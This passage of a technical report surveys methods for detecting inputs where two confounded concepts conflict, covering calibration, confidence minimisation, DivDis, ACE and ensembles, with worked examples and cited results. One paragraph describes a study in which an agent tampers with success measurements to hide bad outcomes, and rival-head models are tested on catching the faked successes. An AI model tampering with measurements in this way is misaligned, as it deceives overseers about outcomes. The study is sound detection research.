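The experimenter would train several networks with each method (ordinary log loss, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup), using different random starts and a range of strengths. They would then apply temperature scaling to every network to remove most of the differences in average confidence on agreement images. They would have to choose all settings, including when to stop training, using only the agreement images kept for calibration.

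The main measure would be the AUROC between agreement and conflict images in the test set. The experimenter defines these groups in advance, so the network's mistakes do not affect the grouping, which avoids the problem that Jaeger and colleagues identified. The test set has 2,897 images of each kind. At an AUROC of around 70%, the sampling error would be only about 0.7 percentage points, so variation between training runs would probably matter more.

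The calculation should compare only images that receive the same answer, then average the results over the two answers. Otherwise the unequal numbers of birds could create a false signal. About 78% of the agreement images have land in the background, while about 78% of the conflict images have water. A network that relies on the background will therefore classify most agreement images as "land bird" and most conflict images as "water bird". Since water birds are rarer in training, its confidence may be lower for "water bird" even when the bird and background match.

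Two more sets of test images would help rule out other reasons for low confidence. One would show birds on backgrounds linked to neither label, such as a street or a kitchen. If confidence fell as much on these as on the conflict images, the method would be responding to an unfamiliar combination of bird and background. The other set would contain blurred agreement images, to test whether the method can distinguish a conflict from a picture that is hard to see.

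The experimenter should also record how often each network's answers on conflict images follow the bird and how often they follow the background. This would reveal whether a method such as label smoothing had only switched the network from one concept to the other, without lowering its confidence on these images.

Waterbirds has only two classes, so temperature scaling can't change the ranking except by undoing rounding errors. A dataset with more classes would test it more fairly. One option is handwritten digits, where each digit has its own background colour in training and the colours are swapped in the conflict images. The experimenter could also vary how vivid the colours are, so that neither concept is always easier to learn.

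Suppose ordinary confidence gives an AUROC of 65% on these tests. If one of the methods lowered average confidence but left the AUROC near 65%, it would not have signalled the conflict. The claim that the method does not signal concept ambiguity would be wrong in these settings if the AUROC rose to about 90% across random starts and on both datasets, and if the conflict images also received clearly lower confidence than the birds on unfamiliar backgrounds and the blurred images. If the AUROC also rose for those two sets, the increase would only show that the method had become better at detecting unusual or difficult photographs.

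## Can a more flexible calibrator or different calibration data supply the signal?

Temperature scaling fits one number on photographs from the training source. A developer could instead use a calibrator whose adjustment varies with the input, or calibrate on photographs from another source.

### Calibrators that read the outputs

Matrix scaling, which replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, can correct each class differently. It has $K^2 + K$ parameters for $K$ classes, or 10,100 for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues found that it overfitted small calibration sets.

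Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed a close relative called Dirichlet calibration, which needs only the classifier's probabilities. They derived its formula by imagining that the lists of probabilities the classifier gives to true lions follow one Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over lists that add up to 1), and those it gives to true huskies follow another. Bayes' rule then gives the corrected probabilities, which have the form

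$$\text{softmax}(W \ln p + b)$$

The developer fits $W$ and $b$ by minimising the log loss on the calibration set, without assuming that a real classifier's probabilities follow Dirichlet distributions. If $W$ only divides every entry by $T$ and $b$ is zero, the result is temperature scaling. To prevent overfitting, Kull and colleagues added a penalty on $b$ and on the entries of $W$ that link different classes.

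Those links let the calibrator correct particular confusions. For a network that reads house numbers, one fitted entry raised the probability of "2" whenever the network gave a high probability to "8", which reduced the number of 2s misread as 8s by 26. The calibrator could learn this because the calibration set contained 2s that the network had misread as 8s. To learn a similar correction for lions on snow, it would need labelled lions that the network had misclassified as huskies because of the snow.

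In tests on 14 image networks, matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration with these penalties often beat temperature scaling. But on many of the networks, the fitted Dirichlet calibrator was very close to temperature scaling, so a single number, the temperature, was nearly enough for data from the original source.

Mattei and Loureiro point out that with two classes, matrix scaling reduces to $az + b$ for a single logit $z$. In the two-feature example with $c = 1$ and 5% wrong labels, the calibration logits are $10$ and $-10$, and the best corrected logits are $2.94$ and $-2.94$. Only $a = 0.294$ and $b = 0$ give these values, which is equivalent to a temperature of 3.4. The lion on snow still gets 91% confidence for "husky".

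A more complicated function of the logit would not solve the problem. A husky on slightly faint snow, at $(-1, -7/3)$, gets a logit of $-1 - 7 = -8$, the same as a lion on snow. A calibrator that sees only the outputs must give both photographs the same confidence, even if its calibration set includes many examples of each.

### A temperature for each input

A calibrator that uses the network's internal features can distinguish such photographs if their features differ. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, use these features to predict a separate temperature for each input. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, turns the features into a short code. Its training clusters the codes for each class around a separate centre. The method then calculates how typical a new code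 is of each class, and a second small network turns those scores into a temperature.

Both networks learn from held-out labelled images. Lowering the temperature reduces the log loss when the classifier is right, and raising it does so when the classifier is wrong. Changing the temperature never changes the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, wrong predictions tended to lie far from the centre of their class, which gave the calibrator a pattern to learn. The method had a lower ECE than scaling with a single temperature, including on shifted test images.

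Joy and colleagues also explain why they did not train the temperature together with the classifier. A large network eventually gets nearly all its training examples right, so almost every update lowers the temperature, and the network "just learns to be confident everywhere". Fitting the temperature on held-out images normally avoids this because the network misclassifies some of them. When the concepts are confounded, however, those mistakes come from blur, unusual poses or wrong labels, not from a conflict between the concepts.

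We can see the consequence by giving the two-feature example a calibrator that knows whether the animal and background match. Let $m$ be $1$ if they match and $-1$ if they conflict, and let the calibrator set

$$\ln T = u + v\,m$$

Every calibration photograph has $m = 1$, so the data determine only the sum $u + v$, which must be $\ln 3.4 \approx 1.22$. On conflict inputs, $\ln T$ is $u - v$, which can take any value.

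| Value of $v$ | Temperature for a lion in desert | Temperature for a lion on snow | Confidence that the lion on snow is a husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 99.97% |
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 91% |
| −1 | 3.4 | 25 | 58% |

All three calibrators fit the calibration set equally well. Gradient descent from $u = v = 0$ would find the first one, because $u$ and $v$ always get the same gradient. The calibrator would then correct the prediction for the lion in the desert and leave the prediction for the lion on snow as overconfident as before.

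A calibrator for a real network might still lower confidence for a photograph of a lion on snow by accident. If the lion made the features unusual for both classes, the method of Joy and colleagues could assign a high temperature. It would probably do the same for a lion on a football pitch, where there is no conflict. If the features mostly represented the snow, they would resemble those of a typical husky photograph, and the method would assign a low temperature.

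*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) compares an input's internal features with those of calibration images to decide whether the prediction is likely to be right or wrong. It calibrates the likely-right predictions normally and pushes the likely-wrong ones towards equal probabilities for all classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this left fewer confident mistakes than standard calibration methods did. But if a lion on snow has features most like those of huskies on snow that the network classified correctly, the method would probably treat the prediction as likely to be right.

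A network's internal features can contain a concept that its answer ignores, as they did in the experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues on joined digits and vehicles. A calibrator with access to these features could presumably learn to detect when the two concepts don't match. However, Vasudeva and colleagues used the ignored concept by retraining the last layer on balanced data that included many mismatched images, and a calibrator would also need mismatched images to learn from.

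### Adding conflict inputs to the calibration set

Suppose that 10% of the calibration photographs in the two-feature example are now conflict inputs, labelled by animal, and that 5% of the labels are wrong in both groups. The classifier follows the background, so its answers match the labels on 95% of agreement inputs and 5% of conflict inputs. Writing $\beta$ for $1/T$ and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a logit into a probability, the best single temperature satisfies

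$$0.9 \times 10\,[\sigma(10\beta) - 0.95] + 0.1 \times 8\,[\sigma(8\beta) - 0.05] = 0$$

The first term comes from the agreement inputs and the second from the conflict inputs. The solution is $\beta \approx 0.2$, or a temperature of 5.0.

A calibrator with a separate temperature for each kind of input could keep the temperature at 3.4 for agreement inputs. For conflict inputs, the classifier is usually wrong and no temperature can change which answer it gives, so the loss keeps falling as the temperature rises and confidence approaches 50%.

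| Calibration | Lion in desert: confidence in "lion" | Lion on snow: confidence in "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict inputs, one temperature | 95% | 91% |
| 10% conflict inputs, one temperature | 88% | 83% |
| 10% conflict inputs, one temperature for each kind | 95% | 50% |

With a single temperature, the conflict inputs lower the model's confidence on every input. The model is now underconfident by 7 points on the lion in desert and still overconfident by 78 points on the lion on snow. Yet the ECE is only 1.6%, because with five equal bins both groups fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 87.6% and accuracy is 86%.

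With separate temperatures, the log loss falls from 0.37 to 0.25, and a threshold of 70% separates the lion in desert from the lion on snow. The lion in faint desert also stays above the threshold, at 89%, because its animal and background match. The conflict inputs now determine $v$ in the earlier formula for $\ln T$, which the agreement inputs alone could not do.

The calibrator requires information about which inputs have the conflict, but not about which concept the developer wanted. If every conflict input had a target of 50% for each class instead of an animal label, the best separate temperature for those inputs would still give 50% confidence. A developer who also has the animal labels can do better by retraining the classifier to recognise lions on snow, and high confidence would then be right.

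So the conflict inputs supply the information, but a single temperature is too limited to use it. A developer without conflict inputs might look for a substitute.

### Calibrating on unrelated images

Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether images unrelated to the task, which are easy to collect, improve calibration when the data change. Their eight tasks included X-rays and mammograms from new scanners, tissue slides from new hospitals, and wildlife photographs from new places. They trained 420 models in total, using six kinds of network trained from scratch and several larger pretrained models.

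The researchers compared temperature scaling with three other post-hoc methods. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, and a second method combines isotonic regression with several temperature adjustments. Energy-based calibration gives each input its own temperature, based on a combined measure of the size of its logits. They ran each method with and without a set of close-up texture pictures about a tenth the size of the calibration set. For temperature scaling, the target for each texture picture divided the probability equally among all the classes.

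For individual models, the texture pictures improved calibration on the shifted data in all eight tasks, regardless of the training loss. The methods that used the pictures did not differ significantly from one another. Energy-based calibration varies the temperature by input, but temperature scaling did at least as well with the same pictures, so the calibration data mattered more than the calibrator's flexibility.

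However, on several tasks, the models that had used texture pictures had a higher calibration error on data from the original source, sometimes substantially higher. When the researchers averaged the predictions of three models, the benefit also disappeared, and the texture pictures often made calibration worse, even on shifted data.

The two-feature example suggests a reason for both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose the developer adds one texture picture for every ten calibration photographs, and the model gives each texture a logit of size 5. With a target of 50% for each class, the best single temperature rises from 3.4 to 3.7. Confidence falls from 95% to 93.5% on the lion in desert and from 91.3% to 89.5% on the lion on snow. This general drop in confidence helps if the model is overconfident on new data, but makes it underconfident on the original data.

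The study measured calibration and did not test whether confidence separates conflict inputs from agreement inputs. In two-class temperature scaling, the texture pictures cannot improve that separation, because they change only the temperature. They could have more effect on a flexible calibrator, but a texture contains neither a lion nor snow, so it provides no example of the two in conflict.

### Training the model to be unsure

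Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, change the model itself. Their method, DCM, starts with a trained classifier and continues training it on two sets of data. On labelled examples it uses the ordinary log loss. On an auxiliary set it uses a loss that is lowest when all classes have equal probability. The total is

$$\text{log loss on labelled data} + \lambda \times \text{confidence loss on auxiliary data}$$

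and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5.

If an input is covered by both losses and its true class probabilities are $\pi_k$, the best prediction is

$$\frac{\pi_k + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}$$

This is the same target as label smoothing with $\alpha = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With two classes, clean labels and $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 83% for the right class. An input covered only by the confidence loss has a target of 50%. DCM can therefore lower confidence more on some inputs than on others. Label smoothing does not do this because it applies to every training example.

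Choi and colleagues propose two ways to build the auxiliary set. In the first, the developer runs the classifier on held-out labelled data and collects its mistakes. They tested this on Waterbirds by splitting the original training images into a training half and a validation half of 2,397 images each. In each half, the bird does not match the background in 120 images (5%).

The table compares four methods on test data where the correlation between bird and background holds, and on test data where it is broken. Selective accuracy is the average accuracy of accepted predictions as the confidence threshold varies. Fine-tuning means further training on the labelled validation images. Self-adaptive training uses the model's own past predictions to adjust the labels and adds an option to abstain.

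| Method | ECE, same correlation | Selective accuracy, same correlation | ECE, broken correlation | Selective accuracy, broken correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 3.4% | 98.7% | 15.1% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.1% | 98.7% | 15.3% | 94.7% |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.7% | 98.6% | 17.5% | 95.1% |
| DCM | 1.8% | 98.7% | 13.9% | 95.0% |

DCM made no difference to selective accuracy when the correlation stayed the same. When the correlation was broken, DCM had the lowest ECE of the four, but it was still large at 13.9%. Selective accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, and part of that gain probably came from better classification, because accuracy on all test images rose from 84.3% to 86.5%.

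Even this modest gain relied on the 120 conflict images in the validation half. A network that mostly follows the background would misclassify many of them, so they would enter the auxiliary set without anyone identifying the background as a problem. If the concepts were fully confounded, there would be no conflict images. In the two-feature example, the auxiliary set would be empty if the labels were clean. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the set would consist of ordinary lions in desert and huskies on snow, and DCM would lower confidence on the inputs where the model should be confident.

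### Using unlabelled images from the new setting

The second way to build the auxiliary set is to collect unlabelled images from where the developer will use the model. This set can contain both familiar and unfamiliar images. The labelled training data partly offset the push towards low confidence on the familiar images, but nothing offsets it on the unfamiliar ones.

Applying the confidence loss to unlabelled photographs can produce the missing signal in the two-feature example. Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, and the training labels are clean. Half the unlabelled photographs are agreement inputs, so the confidence loss has half its usual weight on them, and their best confidence is $(1 + 0.125)/1.25 = 90\%$. The conflict inputs have no labels, so only the confidence loss affects them, and their best confidence is 50%.

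A linear model can meet both targets with weights of about $(1.10, 0.37)$. The animal then contributes about 1.10 to the logit. The background's contribution is about the same size, because its weight multiplies an input of 3, and the two cancel for a lion on snow.

| Photograph | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | 2.20 | 90% |
| Lion in faint desert | 1.83 | 86% |
| Lion on snow | 0 | 50% |

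The lion on snow now ranks well below the lion in faint desert, which none of the four popular methods achieved in this example. Temperature scaling could not produce this ranking because it cannot change the weights. In this linear model, the lion on snow has a target of 50% even if conflict inputs make up only a small share of the unlabelled set.

Deep networks separate unfamiliar inputs less reliably when those inputs resemble the training data. Choi and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as the unfamiliar images. The unlabelled set had 2,500 familiar images and 500 unfamiliar ones. DCM separated the two groups with an AUROC of 81.2%, up from 75.7%. In a similar test with 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, the AUROC fell slightly, from 75.4% to 74.3%. Images from entirely different datasets were often easier to detect. The average AUROC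 over four such datasets, including one of house numbers, was above 99%. But the AUROC was only about 79% when a network trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect scene photographs from Places365.

An image of a lion on snow may be more like the first two tests, because the network has already seen lions and snow separately. It may also be harder than either, since a new animal at least looks different from the training animals. These experiments included no images that combined familiar features in a new way, so we can't tell from them how well the method would detect a conflict in a deep network.

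### Finding conflict inputs without knowing the concepts

A developer who already suspects the background is a problem can photograph lions in a snowy zoo or paste them onto pictures of snow. But that developer can also decide whether the labels refer to the animal and retrain the model accordingly. Low confidence is most useful when nobody has thought of the rival concept, but then the developer doesn't know which photographs to collect.

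Unlabelled images from the new setting partly avoid this problem. In the pneumothorax example, X-rays taken before treatment would include collapsed lungs without drains. A developer who didn't suspect that drains were the problem could still collect these X-rays, because that is when doctors would use the classifier.

But the developer has to collect the images early enough, and they may not include the relevant conflicts. If conflict inputs make up 1% of the new images, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten, and a sample of 100 may well contain none. Choi and colleagues also note that their theoretical guarantee covers only inputs similar to those in the auxiliary set, and that each new setting needs its own fine-tuning.

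DCM also lowers confidence on unlabelled images that differ from the training data for other reasons, such as a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease. A doctor looking at the flagged X-rays might notice that many showed collapsed lungs without drains, but the confidence score alone would not reveal this pattern. To find it automatically, a method would have to use the unlabelled images to compare different explanations of the same labels, for example by training rival classifiers.

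## What does respond to disagreement between concepts?

It takes at least two classifiers to show disagreement between concepts, because the confidence of one cannot show that another would have fitted the same labels and given a different answer. If one classifier responds to the animal and another to the background, a user can see that they disagree about a lion on snow without knowing which concept the developer wanted.

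### Two rival heads in the two-feature example

Suppose a network has two output layers, or heads. The animal head computes a logit of $10a$ and the background head a logit of $10b$, so both classify every training photograph correctly with a logit of size 10. If 5% of the calibration labels are wrong, temperature scaling gives each head a temperature of 3.4 and a confidence of 95%, as it did for the single model.

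For the lion on snow, the animal head gives "lion" 95% and the background head gives "husky" 95%. Both heads are confident, but the average of their probabilities is 50% for each class. Temperature scaling doesn't remove the disagreement, because it never changes either head's predicted class.

A very blurred photograph can also have an average near 50%. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and an average prediction $\bar{p}$, it is

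$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, here in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The difference is the information about the label that a user would gain, on average, by learning which model is right. It is zero if all the models make the same prediction, however unsure they are.

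For the lion on snow, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each head's prediction has 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits. The blurred photograph in the table has both features at a tenth of their usual strength.

| Photograph | Animal head: "lion" | Background head: "lion" | Average | Entropy of average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0 |
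| Lion in faint desert | 95% | 88% | 91% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Very blurred lion in desert | 57% | 57% | 57% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Lion on snow | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Calibration changes the size of this signal. Without temperature scaling, the mutual information for the lion on snow is almost 1 bit. If 20% of the calibration labels are wrong, each head is only 80% confident and the mutual information falls to 0.28 bits. A developer who only checks whether the two heads give different answers gets the same result in all three cases.

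### How DivDis trains rival heads

Ordinary training would not produce these two heads, because both would learn mostly the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* proposes DivDis, which trains them to differ. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled target images from the setting where the developer will use the classifier.

All the heads share the same internal layers, and training minimises a sum of three losses:

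$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The label loss is the usual log loss, and it makes every head $f_i$ fit the labelled data. The next term applies to pairs of heads on the target images:

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \text{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

This loss is also a mutual information, but between two heads' answers over the whole target set. It measures how well one head's answers predict the other's, and training reduces it. Suppose the target set has equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. Two background heads always give the same answer, so their loss is 1 bit. An animal head and a background head give each of the four possible pairs of answers a quarter of the time, so neither answer helps predict the other and the loss is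 zero.

A head that called every target image a lion would also have a loss of zero, since a constant answer predicts nothing. The last term prevents this by keeping each head's share of "lion" answers close to the share the developer expects.

DivDis trains its heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a head that reverses another head's answer on every target image uses the same features as that head.

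In a second stage, the developer chooses a head. DivDis ranks the target images by how far apart the heads' predictions are. The developer labels the top-ranked images and keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the two-feature example, the predictions differ by 90 percentage points on the lion on snow and by 7 on the lion in faint desert. Labeling the lion on snow as "lion" would be enough to select the animal head. The developer can also choose without target labels by comparing heat maps of the image regions that each head uses.

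One test of DivDis used a version of Waterbirds whose training set contains no conflict images. The target images came from the original validation set, where half the birds are on the wrong background. With 16 labels for choosing between two heads, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained copies of a network, reached 34.8%. Using the labels to choose the better of its two members raised this only to 36.0%, so most of the benefit came from training the heads to differ.

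DivDis with four target labels also beat two methods trained directly on 128. These results measure the accuracy of the chosen head. The researchers did not report how well the ranking separates conflict images from agreement images.

### The share of conflict inputs matters

The DivDis loss treats an animal head and a background head as the ideal pair only when half the target images are conflict inputs. If the two classes are equally common, the loss for this pair depends on the share of conflict inputs as follows:

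| Conflict inputs in the target set | Loss for an animal head and a background head |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 100% | 1.00 bits |

At 10%, the heads could lower their loss further by also disagreeing about ordinary photographs, perhaps over an animal's pose. At 100%, the intended pair always gives opposite answers, so it does no better than two identical heads.

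*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a related method, D-BAT, which trains one model normally and then trains another to disagree with it on every target image. This is ideal when every target image is a conflict input. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on images that joined a digit to a car or truck. Each method worked best at the share of conflict inputs that suits its loss, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other shares. If the target set has no conflict inputs, we should expect both methods to do no better than chance.

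*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, ACE, that tries to make the disagreement selective. Some of the researchers are from Aligned AI, the company behind the happy-faces benchmark. A developer using ACE sets a minimum share of conflict inputs, such as 10%. At each training step, ACE selects that share of the target images, choosing those on which the heads already disagree most, and trains the heads to disagree about them more confidently. It doesn't push the heads to agree or disagree on the other target images.

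On average across six datasets with fully confounded concepts, ACE with a 10% minimum did best when 10% of the target images were conflict inputs. With a 50% minimum, it did best when the share was 50% or more but did poorly at lower shares. The developer therefore still has to guess the share, though a rise in held-out loss can show that the guess is too high.

On the original Waterbirds data, which include some conflict images in training, ACE's bird head was right 92.8% of the time and its background head 90.7% of the time. If these mistakes were independent and equally common on all images, the heads would give different answers on about 85% of conflict images and 15% of agreement images. In a set of 1,000 images with 10 conflicts, flagging every disagreement would catch eight or nine of the conflicts and raise about 150 false alarms. Actual detection would probably be worse, because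 the bird head made more mistakes on some combinations of bird and background than on others.

Daniels and colleagues also tested detection more directly. They trained language models to predict whether an agent's actions had a good outcome, using labelled data in which the measurements of success were always accurate. In the unlabelled data, the agent sometimes tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The concepts "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" therefore agreed on all the labelled data but conflicted on about 10% of the unlabelled data. In one of two tasks, ACE separated real successes from faked ones with an AUROC within one percentage point of the best method's 98.5%, even though only the best method used the individual measurements. This is encouraging evidence that rival heads can identify conflict inputs, although ACE assumed that tampering only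 hides bad outcomes, which fixes the direction in which the two concepts can disagree.

### Ordinary ensembles can disagree confidently

Ordinary ensembles have no loss that trains their members to disagree, but random starting weights sometimes lead the members to different answers. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, studied how shortcuts affect this disagreement. They grouped the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and gave each class its own colour in training. They then tested ensembles of three small networks on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from training.

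When every training image had the colour shortcut, the members made almost certain but conflicting predictions for most of the zeros. If three members each give probability 1 to a different class, the average prediction is one third for each class. Its entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and all of it is mutual information because each member's own prediction has zero entropy. In ensembles trained without colours, the mix of uncertainty within members and disagreement between them varied much more. The effect was weaker when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel, and if every training image had that pixel, the members' predictions began to agree again later in training.

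The experiment shows that models can each be certain and still disagree a lot with one another. But an uncoloured zero is an unfamiliar input, since it has neither the colour nor any of the usual digits. A conflict input would be a 5 in the colour of the 1–3 class. Three networks that all rely on colour would probably agree that it belongs to that class, and their mutual information would be close to zero. Wimmer and colleagues note that shortcut learning can occur without any disagreement if all members learn the same shortcut.

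The two-feature example has this problem. Suppose two models start from different random weights, so their logits for the lion on snow are $-7.4$ and $-8.6$ instead of $-8$. After temperature scaling, they give "husky" probabilities of 90% and 93%. Their mutual information is about 0.002 bits, compared with 0.71 for the rival heads.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained 100 image networks on each of three datasets in which several features fitted the labels perfectly. On each dataset, all 100 relied on the same feature: colour for simple shapes, ethnicity for one set of faces and pale skin for another. Losses that reward disagreement, even when applied to real images with new combinations of features, made at most 16% of the networks switch to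 another feature on the shapes, 38% on the first set of faces and 14% on the second. Accuracy on the original data usually fell as well.

Ensembles are better at detecting disagreement between concepts when several features are equally easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial data of this kind, on which separately trained networks relied on different features. When one feature was much simpler than the rest, the networks learned essentially the same boundary and made the same mistakes. An ensemble is therefore most likely to miss a conflict when the unintended concept is much easier to learn than the intended one.

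Ensemble members also rarely disagree on ordinary photographs. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) counted the different answers that five ImageNet models gave to each image. The average was 1.05 on ordinary images and 1.19 on heavily corrupted ones, where 1 means complete agreement. They then trained the models to disagree on difficult training images, so they needed no separate unlabelled set. A cowboy hat drawn in a comic-book style, which could also reasonably be labelled "comic book", was among the images that divided the new ensemble most. But one version of the ensemble gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ones, so counting answers would have been useless as a warning.

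*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reports that a suitably chosen larger network can match the uncertainty benefits of an ordinary ensemble. This suggests that those benefits do not usually come from members learning rival concepts.

### Using calibrated confidence to choose between models

Calibration can help once there are rival models, because it puts their confidence on the same scale. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* uses this in a method called CosMoS, which starts with several classifiers that have different strengths. On Waterbirds, for example, an ordinary classifier got at least 96% of birds right when the background matched the bird, but only about 76% when it didn't. A classifier trained not to rely on the background got at least 93% right when it matched and about 87% when it didn't.

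CosMoS first temperature-scales the classifiers so that they all have a similar ECE. It then groups similar test images into clusters of about 50 and, for each cluster, uses the classifier with the highest average confidence. Averaging over a cluster reduces the noise in individual confidence scores. CosMoS needs no labels from the test setting.

The table gives average accuracy over test sets with many different mixtures of agreement and conflict inputs:

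| Dataset | Best single classifier | Averaged logits | Most confident for each input | Most confident for each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| CelebA | 89.9% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| MetaShift | 82.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| MultiNLI | 81.4% | 82.0% | 81.9% | 81.6% |

Choosing by cluster gave the best results on the three image datasets, though the gains over the best single classifier were only 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. On MultiNLI, clustering did not group similar sentence pairs well enough to help.

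In the two-feature example, the animal head is 95% confident and the background head 88% for a lion in faint desert, so CosMoS would use the animal head, whose feature is clearer. For a lion on snow, both features are clear and both heads are 95% confident, so confidence can't decide between them. Whichever head CosMoS used, the user would see one answer at 95% confidence and no sign of the conflict. A developer who wants a warning has to compare the heads' answers before discarding one.

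Averaging the heads keeps the conflict visible, and temperature scaling each head first can make a large difference. Suppose the animal head gives training photographs logits of size 4 instead of 10, while the other head still gives 10. For the lion on snow, the two logits are $4$ and $-10$, which average to $-3$, so the combined model is 95% confident in "husky". Temperature scaling on ordinary photographs brings both heads to 95% confidence, so the logits for the lion on snow become $2.94$ and $-2.94$. These average to zero, which gives a combined confidence of 50%. The calibration set still has no conflict inputs, but scaling on it corrects an irrelevant difference in scale that had made one head outweigh the other.

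Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tested this kind of combination on 11 realistic shifts, such as photographs from new countries. They calibrated a standard model and a more robust one on data from the original source, then averaged their probabilities. The combination averaged 74.5% accuracy on the shifted data, compared with 65.2% for the standard model and 72.3% for the robust one. Accuracy on the original data rose too.

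The benefit depends on the shortcut being weak or absent in the new data. When the shortcut points to the wrong class, as on conflict inputs, the combined model is less accurate than the robust model alone but more accurate than the other model. Its low confidence on these inputs is still useful to a user who wants a warning.

Both methods assume that someone has already trained models with different strengths. The robust classifiers in the CosMoS experiments learned from training sets that included some conflict inputs. Without such inputs, the classifiers would probably be alike, and CosMoS gains nothing from choosing among similar models. The developer would first need a method like DivDis or ACE to train models that differ.

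### When the rivals are the wrong ones

Rival models can disagree for reasons that don't matter. Benoit and colleagues prove that for any set of $n$ test inputs with two classes, there are $2n - 1$ labellings such that every pair agrees on at most half the inputs and none is more than 50% accurate. A flexible enough network could fit the training data and produce any of them. For 1,000 photographs, a developer could therefore have 1,999 classifiers that differ widely, none of them useful. Training doesn't go this badly in practice, because networks tend to learn some patterns more easily than others, but the result shows that disagreement alone doesn't guarantee that the models have learned sensible concepts.

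Benoit and colleagues found that moving from the best to the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding more models did not make up for the loss. With D-BAT and the second-best combination on fully confounded Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 57.1% with both two and five models.

It is also possible that no head learns the intended concept. *Diversify and Disambiguate* includes a test with four small pictures in each image, any one of which is enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the handwritten digit, 75.1% for the house number, 66.1% for the item of clothing and 53.4% for the CIFAR photograph. Guessing gives 50%, so no head had learned the photograph. If the developer wanted that concept, labelling more target images could not recover it, and the heads could all be wrong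 on an input even when they agreed.

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can also fit the labelled data but disagree over unrelated features. In the lion and husky case, one head might respond to snow and the other to the photograph's brightness. They would disagree about a bright photograph of a husky on snow, where the animal and background don't conflict, and might agree about a lion on snow. Training the model to be unsure on unlabelled images has a similar weakness. With rival heads, a person can at least inspect the images they disagree about and try to work out which feature each head uses.

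Developers without conflict inputs may be able to generate some. Scimeca and colleagues trained diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, on the same confounded data as their classifiers. When they stopped training early enough, some generated images combined features that had never occurred together in that data, such as a particular colour and shape. Training classifiers to disagree on these images moved up to 11% of the classifiers away from colour on the shapes, and up to 23% and 9% away from the dominant feature on the two sets of faces. Using real images usually moved more of the classifiers. Diffusion models trained for longer reproduced the original combinations more faithfully, so they produced fewer conflicts.

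*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) searches for rival models without retraining the network. It adds small adjustable layers to a trained model and looks for settings that preserve its accuracy but change its predictions. The method found multiple such variants on digits, chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. Producing rivals this way takes less computation, but a developer would still have to check whether their differences correspond to concepts that anyone might have meant by the labels.
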